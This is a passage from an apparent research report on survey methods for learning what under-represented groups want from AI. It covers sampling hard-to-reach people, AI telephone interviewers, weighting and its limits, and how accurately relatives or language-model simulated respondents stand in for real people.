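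Leonard (2025), in *Conducting Respondent-Driven Sampling with Ethnic Minority Populations*, reviewed 39 studies that used respondent-driven sampling and took seven months on average. Several American studies paid participants $50 for an interview and $20 for each person they recruited. At those rates, 500 interviews starting from ten initial participants would cost $34,800 in payments alone. If those interviews provide only as much information as 45 to 85 independent ones, the cost per independent interview is roughly $400 to $770.

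Participants can also fail to recruit others. In a study of Somali immigrants in Minnesota, 11 seeds led to a sample of 1,156, but a study of Polish immigrants in London needed 711 seeds to reach a sample of 778. Leonard recommends checking beforehand that members of the group know each other, choosing varied seeds with the help of community organisations, and keeping some seeds in reserve.

The method works well for a developer who wants to learn which rules undocumented migrants propose and which ones nearly all of them support, but it can't reliably distinguish 45% support from 55%.

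### Sampling times and places

Time-and-place sampling can reach homeless people even if they don't know many others who are homeless. Researchers list the places where homeless people eat, sleep or gather, such as shelters, soup kitchens, day centres and streets, and divide the opening hours into time slots. They draw some combinations of place and time at random, visit each place at the chosen time, and invite everyone present, or for example every third person, to take part.

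People who visit a place often are more likely to be there when researchers survey it, so researchers ask how often each person comes and give frequent visitors less weight. Suppose 50 people eat at a soup kitchen every day and another 70 come once a week, ten on each day. On any given day, 50 of the 60 people present (83%) are daily visitors, but daily visitors are only 42% of the 120 people who use the kitchen. Giving each daily visitor one seventh the weight of a weekly visitor corrects this.

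The costs are moderate because many interviews take place at one site, but mapping the sites takes time and the map quickly goes out of date. The method misses homeless people who sleep on friends' sofas or avoid services altogether, and weighting cannot make up for people who never visit a listed place. Goel and Salganik mention a similar problem in a Brazilian city, where time-and-place sampling of men who have sex with men found far fewer poor men than respondent-driven sampling did, and researchers believed the respondent-driven figures.

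Researchers can also combine the two methods by giving people at a shelter coupons for homeless acquaintances who never go there.

### Small languages, reading difficulties and disabilities

The people researchers find also need to understand the questions. A translator may have to explain "chatbot" in a language that has no word for it, and a second translator should translate the result back to reveal changes in meaning. Written translations are sometimes more useful than researchers expect. Leonard cites a study in Thailand in which Cambodian and Burmese migrants read little Thai but could read their own languages.

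People who answer aloud don't need to write, but their answers have to be transcribed. The Philippine news organisation Rappler, one of the OpenAI-funded teams, held discussions about AI online and in person. OpenAI reports that speech recognition tools such as Whisper had difficulty transcribing Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon. These are major languages of the Philippines, so the tools would probably do worse with smaller ones. Software has improved since then, but a developer should still have a fluent speaker check a sample of recordings in each language before relying on the transcripts. Otherwise, moderators could delete garbled statements as nonsense.

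People who can't read can listen to two chatbot replies and point to a picture for the one they prefer. Blind people can answer by telephone or use a web form that works with a screen reader. Many deaf people would rather sign than read, so they need questions on video and an interviewer who signs.

People with intellectual disabilities can often answer short, illustrated questions similar to those for children. They may also need more time and a supporter who knows how they communicate. The supporter should explain the question without suggesting an answer, and should not be someone whose care the person fears losing. Interviewers can ask a few questions twice with the options reversed, to see whether the person keeps picking the last option.

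Partner organisations, such as disability groups and migrant associations, can help researchers reach people who are on no list. They know the words these people use and can vouch for the researchers. But their members may be better connected or more politically active than others in the group, so a developer should work with several organisations and also recruit people outside their membership lists.

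### Interviews conducted by AI

A language model with a synthetic voice could make interviews cheaper and offer them in many languages. Unlike a recorded call, it can process spoken answers and follow up on unclear ones. In *Mic Drop or Data Flop?*, Tirumala, Jain and colleagues (2025) conclude that such systems already outperform older automated calls, but that they still make transcription errors and their follow-up questions vary in quality. Most of these researchers work for a company that develops AI interviewers.

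The most encouraging results come from rural India. *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (Maurya, 2026) compared several ways of asking 315 women ten questions, some about menstruation and contraception. Most of the women had no more than a primary education. They answered 46% of the questions when a local volunteer read them from a paper form, 51% on a web form and 74% in a phone call with a plain automated voice. They answered 83% when an AI caller spoke respectfully and reminded them that they could skip questions, and 89% when it also used local forms of address and made listening sounds such as "hmm".

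The women may have found it less embarrassing to talk to a machine than to a volunteer from the area, but nobody told them it was one. Maurya did not assign the methods at random or check whether the answers were accurate. A volunteer had recruited each woman beforehand, so the results do not show how many would have accepted a call from a stranger. This prior recruitment may explain much of the contrast with the recorded calls in Pakistan.

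Many people hang up when an AI system has to persuade them to take a survey without human help. In *AI Telephone Surveying*, Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues (2025) tested such a system on 104 members of a US panel who had chosen to take surveys by telephone. This group probably includes many offline people. Seventy picked up, 29 of them hung up during the introduction, which told them that the caller was an AI, and 30 finished. An earlier version had sometimes recorded "liberal" as "somewhat liberal" without asking what the person meant. The researchers fixed this before the second round, but such errors are easy to miss because the data look normal.

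*Telephone Surveys Meet Conversational AI* (Lang and Eskenazi, 2025) reports that an AI completed 131 telephone interviews in Peru from 2,539 calls (5%), mostly with university students. Lang and Eskenazi's employer, the research company 60 Decibels, says its human callers get a much higher response rate, but the AI still reached the target number of interviews in three days. The company rates the AI about as highly as a first-time human interviewer. The AI got answers to structured questions that were nearly as good as those human interviewers get, but it drew out less detail on open-ended ones.

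These hang-ups are a particular problem for surveys about AI, because people who dislike AI are probably more likely to hang up on an AI interviewer. If 60% of those who dislike AI hang up, but only 30% of the others do, an evenly split population becomes a sample in which 36% dislike AI. A human interviewer would be safer for such a survey, at least for the introduction.

Marlar and Leon note in *Gallup Launches Research on AI Phone Interviewing* that in countries such as the United States it may be illegal for an AI to dial people automatically or obtain their consent, so a person may have to do both. Gallup has tested AI interviews with more than half a million call attempts in seven languages, but has not yet published completion rates.

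People who stay on the line seem to accept AI interviewers. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents knew they were dealing with an AI and still rated it above the midpoint for friendliness, clarity and impartiality. But spoken and typed interviews produced different styles of answer, so comparing them needs the same caution as comparing the British telephone and online samples.

### Which method suits which group

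| Group | Feasible method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline people in rich countries | Random sample of addresses, with paper or telephone | Few of those invited join a panel |
| Offline people in low-income countries | Home visits, then calls by human interviewers | Cost; people without phones drop out of later rounds |
| Prisoners | Random sample of prisons, with private interviews | The authorities control access |
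| Children | Random sample of schools, with a few children from each | Misses children who are not in school |
| Refugees in reception centres | Lists of residents, with independent interviewers | Fear that answers will affect an asylum claim |
| Undocumented migrants | Respondent-driven sampling | Very imprecise percentages |
| Homeless people | Time-and-place sampling | Misses people who avoid services |
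| Speakers of small languages | Home visits by bilingual interviewers, arranged with local organisations | Few translators; poor speech recognition |
| People who cannot read | Interviews by voice, with pictures | Others may overhear |
| People with disabilities | Address sample with adapted forms and supported interviews | Supporters may influence answers |

AI value elicitation has used only a few of these methods. Rappler's team held discussions in person, and Karya's workers in India judged AI replies in their own languages. The British surveys used telephone and paper, but not to ask how a chatbot should behave. AI interviewers have so far questioned people who were already online. Anthropic (2025) recruited the 1,250 professionals in its first trial through websites for paid online tasks. None of the large exercises compared above used respondent-driven or time-and-place sampling.

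It is probably easiest to start with a panel that already has offline members, because a developer can hire one rather than build it. Reaching homeless people and undocumented migrants requires separate projects, which could take months to organise.

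## How much can weighting repair?

Researchers who can't afford to recruit more people from a group can instead give extra weight to the members who answered. This is impossible if nobody from the group answered. It works well if enough members answered and their views match those of the members who didn't, but the views often differ. In the most thorough test on opt-in panels, even the best weighting removed only about 30% of the average error.

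### Post-stratification, raking and multilevel models

In post-stratification, researchers divide the population into cells, such as rural women over 65. They calculate the average answer in each cell and combine the averages according to the cells' shares of the population:

estimate = sum over all cells of (share of the population × average answer in the cell)

Suppose rural people make up 50% of a population but only 100 of 1,000 survey respondents. A rule for chatbots is approved by 60% of the urban respondents and 50% of the rural ones, so unweighted approval is 59%. To match the population, each rural respondent gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 and each urban respondent gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56. Weighted approval is then 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 50% = 55%.

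Post-stratification requires the population size of every cell, but a census may report how many people are old and how many are rural without reporting how many are both. Raking requires only the separate totals. It adjusts the sample's weights to match one total, then the next, and repeats until all of them match. The table shows raking for 100 respondents from a population that is half old and half rural.

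| Step | Young urban | Young rural | Old urban | Old rural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 50 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| After matching age | 41.7 | 8.3 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| After matching residence | 26.3 | 20.0 | 23.7 | 30.0 |
| After several rounds | 28.2 | 21.8 | 21.8 | 28.2 |

Matching residence undoes the match on age, because 53.7% of the weighted sample is now old, so the two adjustments are repeated until both age and residence match the population. The shares of combined groups may still be wrong. If 35% of the population is both old and rural, raking still gives this group only 28.2% of the weight.

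Smaller cells contain people who are more alike, but they also contain fewer respondents. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, divided American voters into 176,256 cells by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and past vote. They had about 346,000 respondents, or two per cell on average. Averages based on two people are useless, so they used multilevel regression with post-stratification, usually called MRP. A statistical model first predicts the answer in each cell:

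log-odds of support = baseline + effect of age + effect of education + effect of state + …

The model estimates an effect for each category and pulls it towards zero if few people belong to that category. A prediction for old rural women in Wyoming therefore uses answers from other old people, other women and other people in Wyoming. The researchers then average the predictions, weighting each group by its share of the population, as in ordinary post-stratification.

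MRP needs a separate model for every question. That is practical for an election, but Collective Constitutional AI had 275 statements, and each participant saw fewer than half of them.

### The cost in precision

Weighting makes results less precise, because a few people's answers count for a lot. Statisticians call the loss the design effect:

design effect = sum over all cells of (share of the population)² / (share of the sample)

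In the rural example, this is 0.5² / 0.1 + 0.5² / 0.9 = 2.78. The effective sample size is 1,000 / 2.78 = 360, so the margin of error grows from about 3 points to about 5. The table shows how the loss depends on the number of rural respondents.

| Rural respondents out of 1,000 | Weight of each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1.7 | 840 |
| 200 | 2.5 | 640 |
| 100 | 5 | 360 |
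| 50 | 10 | 190 |
| 10 | 50 | 40 |
| 0 | None possible | None |

Raising the number of rural respondents from 50 to 100 nearly doubles the effective sample size, even if the total stays at 1,000. A developer with money to interview a few more people should therefore choose them from the group with the largest weights.

Researchers sometimes cap large weights instead. Capping the rural weight at 3 would raise the effective sample size to about 540 but cut rural people's share of the result from 50% to 37.5%.

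### The assumption behind every weight

All three methods assume that, within each cell, the people who answered resemble those who did not. A web survey can easily violate this. Suppose 37% of rural people are offline, which is ITU's estimate for the world, and only 30% of those offline approve of the rule, compared with 50% of those online. Suppose also, for simplicity, that urban approval is 60% both online and offline. True rural approval is then 0.63 × 50 + 0.37 × 30 = 42.6%, and true approval in the whole population is 51.3%. Weighting moves the estimate from 59% to 55%, which removes only about half of the error because the 100 rural respondents were all online.

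Weighting can also make an estimate worse. If online rural people were unusually keen on the rule, with 70% approving, true approval would be 57.6% and the raw estimate would be 61%. The weighted estimate would be further off, at 65%, because weighting counts these untypical people's answers more heavily.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a formula that shows when weighting pays. It extends the one that Bradley and colleagues used for the vaccine surveys, in which ρ is the correlation between whether people answer and what they would say. If the sample is a small part of the population, the weighted version is approximately:

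error = ρ(weighted) × √(design effect) × √((N − n) / n) × σ

The design effect increases the error, so weighting helps only if it reduces the correlation enough to more than offset that increase. In the rural example, the design effect multiplies the error by √2.78, or 1.67, so the correlation has to fall by more than 40%. It falls by about 71%, so weighting helps. When both bias and chance are counted, the raw survey was as accurate as a random sample of about 40 people, and the weighted survey is as accurate as one of about 120. The figure of 360 was too high because the design effect measures only the loss of precision, not bias.

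Meng doubts that weights can ever make a large self-selected sample as good as its size suggests. In data on the 2016 US election, the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it was only about −0.005. Even so, that correlation would make answers from 2.3 million voters worth about as much as a random sample of 400. The correlation in a true random sample would typically be about 100 times smaller. Researchers rarely know enough about why people answer to construct weights that bring it close to that level.

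### Tests against known results

The best example of successful weighting is the election study by Wang and colleagues, which polled Xbox users during the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of voters, and people under 30 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of voters. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost. After MRP, the estimate for the day before the election was within 0.6 percentage points of Barack Obama's actual share of the two-party vote. Even for women aged 65 and over, who are not typical Xbox users, the estimate of Obama's share was 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in an exit poll.

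The study's large sample helped a great deal. Only 7% of respondents were women, but that was still roughly 24,000 people, whereas a survey of 1,000 with the same imbalance would have 70. Knowing each person's party, ideology and previous vote also helped a great deal, because together these predict the next vote very well. An earlier exit poll supplied the number of voters in each cell. Nobody has comparable population figures for opinions about how a chatbot should behave.

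Results are less impressive when a survey covers many topics. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, used more than 30,000 interviews from three opt-in panels and compared the answers with 24 figures from high-quality government surveys. They tried raking and two more elaborate methods, alone and in combination, but not MRP. One set of weights used only demographics. The other added party, ideology, voter registration and whether people were evangelical Christians. The approximate average errors were:

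| Weighting | All 24 questions | Questions on political engagement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 points | 22.3 points |
| Demographics | 7.5 points | 19.4 points |
| Demographics and political variables | 6 points | 10.6 points |

The choice of variables mattered much more than the choice of method. Elaborate methods improved on raking by at most 0.3 points on average, and a sample of 8,000 was barely more accurate than one of 2,000. Political variables helped most on political questions and slightly increased the error on questions about personal finance, so a variable is useful only if it relates to the subject.

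Surveys about AI usually weight or set quotas only by demographics. Weighting by AI use as well is promising, since users and non-users differ in how much they worry about AI. In Britain, a developer could set these weights using a government survey, which found that 59% of adults had recently used generative AI. This would correct for having too many AI users in the sample, but not for having too many people who like surveys.

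There is also direct evidence that people in the same cell can differ. Kennedy and colleagues compared nine opt-in samples and found that a good demographic match did not predict accuracy. The two least accurate samples matched the population very well before weighting. Average errors were 11.3 points for Black adults and 15.1 points for Hispanic adults. Some of the Hispanic respondents may have been bogus, like some in Pew's later studies. Weighting would make that problem worse, because a bogus respondent with a weight of 5 counts five times.

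Good recruitment also seems to have mattered more than good weights in the three vaccine surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined. One was the US Census Bureau's Household Pulse, which had about 75,000 responses per round. People with no more than a high school education made up 14% of one round's respondents but 39% of adults. Weighting corrected for education, age, sex, race and state, yet the survey still overestimated vaccine uptake by 14 percentage points in May 2021. The researchers also reweighted the small, accurate panel using only age and gender, two of the main variables behind the Facebook survey's weights. The panel's error rose by 1 point, to about 2 points, while the Facebook survey was off by 11 at the time.

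Weighting did even less in India, where only about 40% of adults were active Facebook users. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) found that the Indian version of the Facebook survey overestimated vaccine uptake by an average of 37 percentage points. With about 25,000 responses a week, it was typically as accurate as a random sample of two people. The weights adjusted for age and gender, but 75% of the weighted sample lived in towns, compared with 31% of people in the census.

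A telephone survey in India weighted its sample by education, income, social group and rural residence, and the weighted sample closely matched the census. The survey still overestimated vaccine uptake by 14 points on average. Rural people who answered the phone were presumably more likely to be vaccinated than those who didn't. Some respondents may also have falsely said they were vaccinated, which weighting can't correct.

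### Rankings and changes over time

A biased survey can still be useful for comparisons. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, defend the US Facebook survey, which they helped to run. They accept that it overestimated vaccination but point out that its purpose was to detect changes over time and differences between places. On 27 March 2021, one of its worst dates, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately. They were replying to an early version of the paper by Bradley and colleagues, who answered in the final version that the survey's bias grew over time and so distorted trends too.

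Later evidence partly supports the defence. Yang and colleagues found that the Indian survey's median error was 39 points for the vaccination rate but only 0.3 points for the change from one week to the next. Most of the bias was the same in both weeks and cancelled out.

A developer that picks the most popular statements also needs only their ranking, so a bias that raised support for every statement by 5 points would do no harm. But missing people probably differ from respondents more on some statements than on others. Offline people, for example, may care much more than others about being able to reach a human and little about whether a chatbot uses humour, and leaving them out would then change the ranking.

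### An audit of the Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project recruits participants online from dozens of countries for its Global Dialogues surveys. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield, 2026) measured how well seven of these surveys matched the world's population. Hadfield works for the organisation, but the results are unfavourable to it.

The index compares each cell's share of the sample, p, with its share of the population, q:

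index = 1 − ½ × sum over all cells of |p − q|

A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means that the sample and the population have no cells in common. In the rural example, the score is 1 − ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.6, because 40% of the sample would have to move from town to countryside. The average scores for the Global Dialogues were:

| Comparison | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gender | 0.99 |
| Continent | 0.83 |
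| Country | 0.60 |
| Country and religion | 0.50 |
| Country and urban or rural residence | 0.42 |
| Country, gender and age | 0.34 |

The dialogues had almost exactly the right numbers of men and women, but this is little evidence that they had enough old women in Indonesia. The last comparison has 2,699 cells, so even an ideally chosen sample of 1,000 would score only about 0.79. The dialogues reached about 43% of that maximum.

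Hadfield also calculated how much weighting would reduce the effective sample size. The surveys had 1,075 participants on average, but when weighted for country, gender and age, their average effective sample size was 189, which implies a margin of error of about 7 points. Weighting accounts for only part of this drop, since the average design effect of 3.04 would leave about 350 people. The calculation also leaves out participants whose cells do not match the population data, who were about half of the total, judging by the published figures.

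Weighting by country and urban or rural residence gives a worse result: a design effect of 11.41, an effective sample of about 96, and a margin of error of about 10 points. Here nearly all of the loss comes from weighting, because the surveys reached so few rural people. With that margin, finding 55% support for a rule in a dialogue would not show whether most of the world agreed, even if the rural participants were perfectly typical.

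For comparison, Hadfield scored seven rounds of the World Values Survey, a long-running project that draws probability samples in each country.

| Average per round | Global Dialogues | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,075 | 57,600 |
| Countries | 59 | 40 |
| Score for country, gender and age | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Score for country and residence | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Effective sample for country, gender and age | 189 | 5,695 |

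The Global Dialogues match the world's population better because they include more countries, which gives some support to the organisers' claim to have the most representative signal of what people want from AI. But the World Values Survey is far more precise about the people it covers, and its probability samples make those people more likely to be typical of their cells. The index doesn't measure how typical they are, so a sample of AI enthusiasts with the right ages and nationalities would get the same score.

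Surveys with a smaller target population did better on both measures. Afrobarometer scored 0.53 and had an effective sample of about 16,000 when Hadfield compared it only with the countries it covers. A developer with a limited budget might learn more from a good survey of one region than from a sparse sample of the whole world.

### Cells with nobody in them

A weight multiplies the answers in a cell, so it has no effect on a cell without answers. Each of the Global Dialogues had at most 1,280 participants for 2,699 cells, so it must have left more than 1,400 cells empty. Hadfield's effective sample sizes therefore describe only the people in the world's population whose cells had at least one participant.

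Researchers can deal with an empty cell in several ways, but each relies on a guess. If they drop the cell, they assume that its members think, on average, like everyone else. If they merge it with a neighbouring cell, they assume that the two groups think alike. MRP produces a figure for an empty cell by adding up effects from other cells, which fails if a combination of traits has an effect of its own. For example, being old and being offline might each have little effect on someone's views but a large effect together. Some researchers would fill the cell with simulated respondents, whose answers are also predictions.

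Some empty cells are easy to overlook. The cell for offline rural people is always empty in a web survey, even one with 100 rural respondents that seems to cover rural people. In Anthropic's Public Record survey, weighting by age also hides the absence of offline pensioners. A developer can reveal such gaps by listing internet access, imprisonment and language as cells, even if it has no data for them.

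### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

Researchers can calculate how much missing people's answers could change a result without assuming anything about what those people think. Support for a rule would be lowest if every missing person opposed it and highest if they all supported it. In the rural example, offline rural people are 18.5% of the population. The other 81.5% contribute 45.75 points of support, so the total lies between 45.75% and 64.25%. Sampling error widens this range by about 3.5 points at each end.

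The gap between the bounds always equals the missing group's share of the population. The table applies this to ITU's figures for offline people, assuming that 60% of online people support a rule.

| Population | Share offline | Possible support | Offline support below which there is no majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income countries | 7% | 55.8% to 62.8% | None; the majority is safe |
| World | 24% | 45.6% to 69.6% | 18% |
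| Low-income countries | 68% | 19.2% to 87.2% | 45% |

A web survey in a high-income country can establish a 60% majority for the rule even if every offline person opposes it, but in a low-income country it establishes almost nothing.

Bounds are often too wide to be useful because they allow for extreme cases, such as a group in which nobody supports the rule. In a sensitivity analysis, researchers find the point at which the conclusion would change and judge whether it is plausible. In the rural example, the majority disappears if fewer than 23% of offline rural people approve of the rule. Approval among online rural people is 50%, so the two groups would have to differ by more than 27 points. In the British survey of people who rarely go online, the largest gap on AI's expected impact was 22 points, though with a wide margin of error. The majority would probably remain, but a careful developer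 would report it only as likely.

Researchers can also assume in advance a limit on how much offline and online rural people differ. With a limit of 20 points, total support lies between 51.3% and 58.7%. With a limit of 30 points, it lies between 49.5% and 60.6%, so support could fall short of a majority. Publishing both ranges lets readers choose the assumption they find believable.

This works for votes and averages but not for group-aware consensus. If a missing group would form its own cluster, a statement that scores 0.81 without it could end up anywhere between 0 and 0.81, however small the group is. Weighting doesn't help, because the formula ignores a cluster's size once it exists. Bounds on the national result also don't show what the missing people want, because support among them could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

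A few interviews can narrow the range much more than any calculation. Suppose the developer telephones a random sample of 100 offline rural people and 30% of them approve of the rule, with a margin of error of 9 points. Because offline rural people are 18.5% of the population, that margin adds only about 1.7 points of uncertainty to the total. The estimate becomes 51.3%, with an overall margin of about 4 points. The result is still too close to call, but it no longer depends on assuming that offline people think like their online neighbours.

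## Can someone else, or a language model, answer for them?

Relatives who predict which treatments a patient would choose are right about two thirds of the time. The best language models predict national survey results about as accurately as a random sample of 20 to 50 people. They are less accurate in countries where many people are offline. Predictions like these can supplement a small survey of a missing group, but they can't replace the survey.

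A developer can check whether a stand-in, human or machine, gets the group's average right, gets individuals right, preserves the variety of their views, and makes errors that lean towards its own opinions. A stand-in can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose 60 of 100 prisoners want chatbots to give legal advice and 40 do not. A stand-in that answers yes for 60 prisoners picked at random gets the average exactly right, but it is right about only 52 or so individuals. One that answers yes for everybody is right about 60 individuals, but it overestimates support by 40 points and misses everyone who disagrees.

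An accurate average is enough for a simple majority vote, but group-aware consensus also requires realistic variety in the answers, because the software forms opinion groups from differences in how people vote.

### Parents, relatives and politicians

In many medical studies, children answer questions about their quality of life and their parents also answer for them. Researchers use an intraclass correlation to measure how closely the two sets of answers agree. It is 1 if every parent gives the same answer as their child and about 0 if parents' answers are unrelated to their own child's. The table shows results from *Health-related quality of life in children with HIV/AIDS*, a study of 105 pairs in Nepal, and from *Early intervention influences positively quality of life*, which covers about 180 nine-year-olds, most born prematurely.

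| Subject | Children with HIV in Nepal | Nine-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Emotions | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Friends and social life | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| School | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Parents did best on physical health, which they can see, and worst on school, where they are not present. Other studies mostly found a similar pattern. *Is there a difference between child self-ratings and parent proxy-ratings*, a review of research on children with ADHD, found that four of 11 studies reported better agreement on physical health than on social and emotional matters, while one reported the opposite. In *Six years beyond pediatric trauma*, parents and children agreed strongly on everything except emotions, which parents tended to rate worse than their children did.

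Some participants in UNICEF's discussions with AI companies wondered whether caregivers could answer for children. Parents can probably report whether a child has a phone, but they are less reliable on why the child confides in a chatbot. Most of the parents in UNICEF's survey had never used AI, so they would also be guessing about the technology.

When a patient is unconscious, doctors ask relatives what the patient would have wanted. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise a 2006 review of 16 studies that tested how accurately stand-ins answer such questions. Patients stated which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, such as being in a coma, and their stand-ins independently predicted the answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the stand-ins were right 68% of the time. According to *Promoting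 advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, accuracy was 79% for decisions about the patient's current health but 58% for situations involving dementia.

In the review, stand-ins whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and people who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand were no more accurate than those who had not. However, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study in which earlier discussions were associated with 29% higher accuracy.

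High accuracy can also mean very little. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients considered whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and their stand-ins predicted 96% of the answers correctly. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so someone who answered yes for everybody would have been right 97.5% of the time. The stand-ins identified only one of the five patients who would refuse. Researchers use a statistic called kappa to allow for this:

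kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Chance alone would produce agreement of 0.975² + 0.025² = 95.1%, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) = 0.18, which is close to no agreement beyond chance. The stand-ins still got the total exactly right, predicting that 195 patients would accept, as 195 did. A developer could therefore have used their answers to measure overall support, but would have learned almost nothing about who objected.

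Individual errors don't always cancel out. If 80% of a group supports a rule, and stand-ins are right 68% of the time about supporters and opponents alike, they will report support of about 0.8 × 68% + 0.2 × 32% = 61%. These errors pull every result towards an even split. A developer who knew the error rate could reverse the calculation, but measuring it requires real answers from the group.

Relatives may be worse at answering for patients from disadvantaged groups. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study of African-American dialysis patients in which patients and their stand-ins agreed on end-of-life care goals only 35% of the time. In the same study, 60% of the stand-ins were unsure how the patient would feel about continuing treatment.

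Stand-ins also let their own wishes influence their answers. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people thought they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. Something similar happens in politics. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) compared the estimates of 3,765 US politicians with voters' opinions on nine issues and found that politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies. In an early version of the research, quoted by the political science website Good Authority, conservative politicians were off by more than 20 percentage points and liberal ones by several.

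Projection can't be the whole explanation, because liberals who projected their own views would have overestimated support for liberal policies. But a researcher interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *elites misperceive the public* also found a large "false consensus effect", in which members of the elite believe that the public thinks as they do. The director of a prisoners' charity or a teacher who speaks for pupils may well have the same tendency. A developer can look for it by asking stand-ins for their own opinion as well as their estimate of the group's. If the two nearly always match across many stand-ins, the estimates probably contain little information about the group. (Whether such people have any authority to speak for the group is a different question from whether they are accurate.)

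### How researchers make a simulated respondent

*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) describes a basic method that starts with a table of 500 imaginary US adults whose genders, ages, regions and levels of education add up to known totals. For each row, the researchers write a prompt that describes an adult with those traits, add a survey question with its answer options, and accept only answers from the list. They then count the 500 answers to get a survey result.

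A profile can range from a single trait to the transcript of a two-hour interview. Without a profile, a model's answers lean towards the views of younger, better-educated and more liberal people, according to *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026).

Researchers can also ask a model directly what percentage of a group would choose each option, without simulating individual people. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that averaging the answers of 16 simulated people did not consistently beat this direct estimate. Role-play therefore does not seem to make the averages more accurate, though it makes the output look like a survey.

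Simulated respondents became popular after Argyle, Busby and colleagues published *Out of One, Many* in 2023. They gave a language model the backgrounds of real survey participants and reported that the resulting "silicon samples" reproduced how different groups had answered, according to *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026). *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) found large differences between models' opinions and those of US demographic groups. In 2024, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues found that simulated answers came close to survey averages but varied too little, and sometimes reversed the relationship between a trait and an opinion.

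Researchers already use the method on questions about AI. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) simulates adults with different skill levels and has them evaluate Canada's national AI strategy.

The best-known critique concerns how models portray social groups. For *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) recruited 3,200 Americans and covered 16 identities, such as Black women, baby boomers and people with impaired vision. Some participants answered as themselves and others imitated a group they did not belong to. The researchers then checked which set of answers was more similar to those of four language models.

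For some groups, the models sounded like outsiders. In 18 of 24 comparisons, the models' answers about life with impaired vision were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to what people with impaired vision had written. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration in the role of a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. The researchers suggest that this happens because online text seldom reveals who wrote it. When a text does name a group, the writer may well be an outsider.

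The models' answers also varied less than those of people within each group. In 100 answers to the same question, GPT-4 typically covered only three of five possible positions. Raising the randomness of its output did not solve this, because the text became gibberish before it became as varied as people's answers. Training rewards a model for producing the most likely text, which favours a group's most common view over its rarer ones.

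The four models date from 2023, and the researchers found no clear sign that they imitated outsiders when judging whether a message was offensive. But the researchers expect both problems to persist in newer models as long as developers train them to predict online text. Later studies have also found too little variety.

### Models built from long interviews

More information about each person might solve these problems. Researchers call a model with detailed information about one real person a digital twin. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, thinking and economic preferences. They then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins, measuring 164 outcomes, such as ratings of how acceptable it is for an algorithm to choose whom to hire.

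The extra information hardly helped. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748, models with only demographic information scored 0.746, models with no personal information scored 0.734 and random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged 0.20, so a twin only weakly predicted whether that person would favour something more or less than other people. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins' average answers were about as accurate as the averages from a random sample of eight to ten people.

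The twins' answers were also more favourable to technology than those of the people they represented. They were more accepting of hiring by algorithm and described targeted online advertising as less intrusive. This is a particular problem for AI value elicitation because people recruited online already seem more optimistic about AI than others, so filling the gaps in an online sample with simulated respondents could add to the bias instead of correcting it.

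Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) report better results in an updated version of their study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and views. A model then predicted each person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of social attitudes, excluding questions that overlapped with the interview.

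| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Giving everyone the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model with demographic information | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model with the same information, also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

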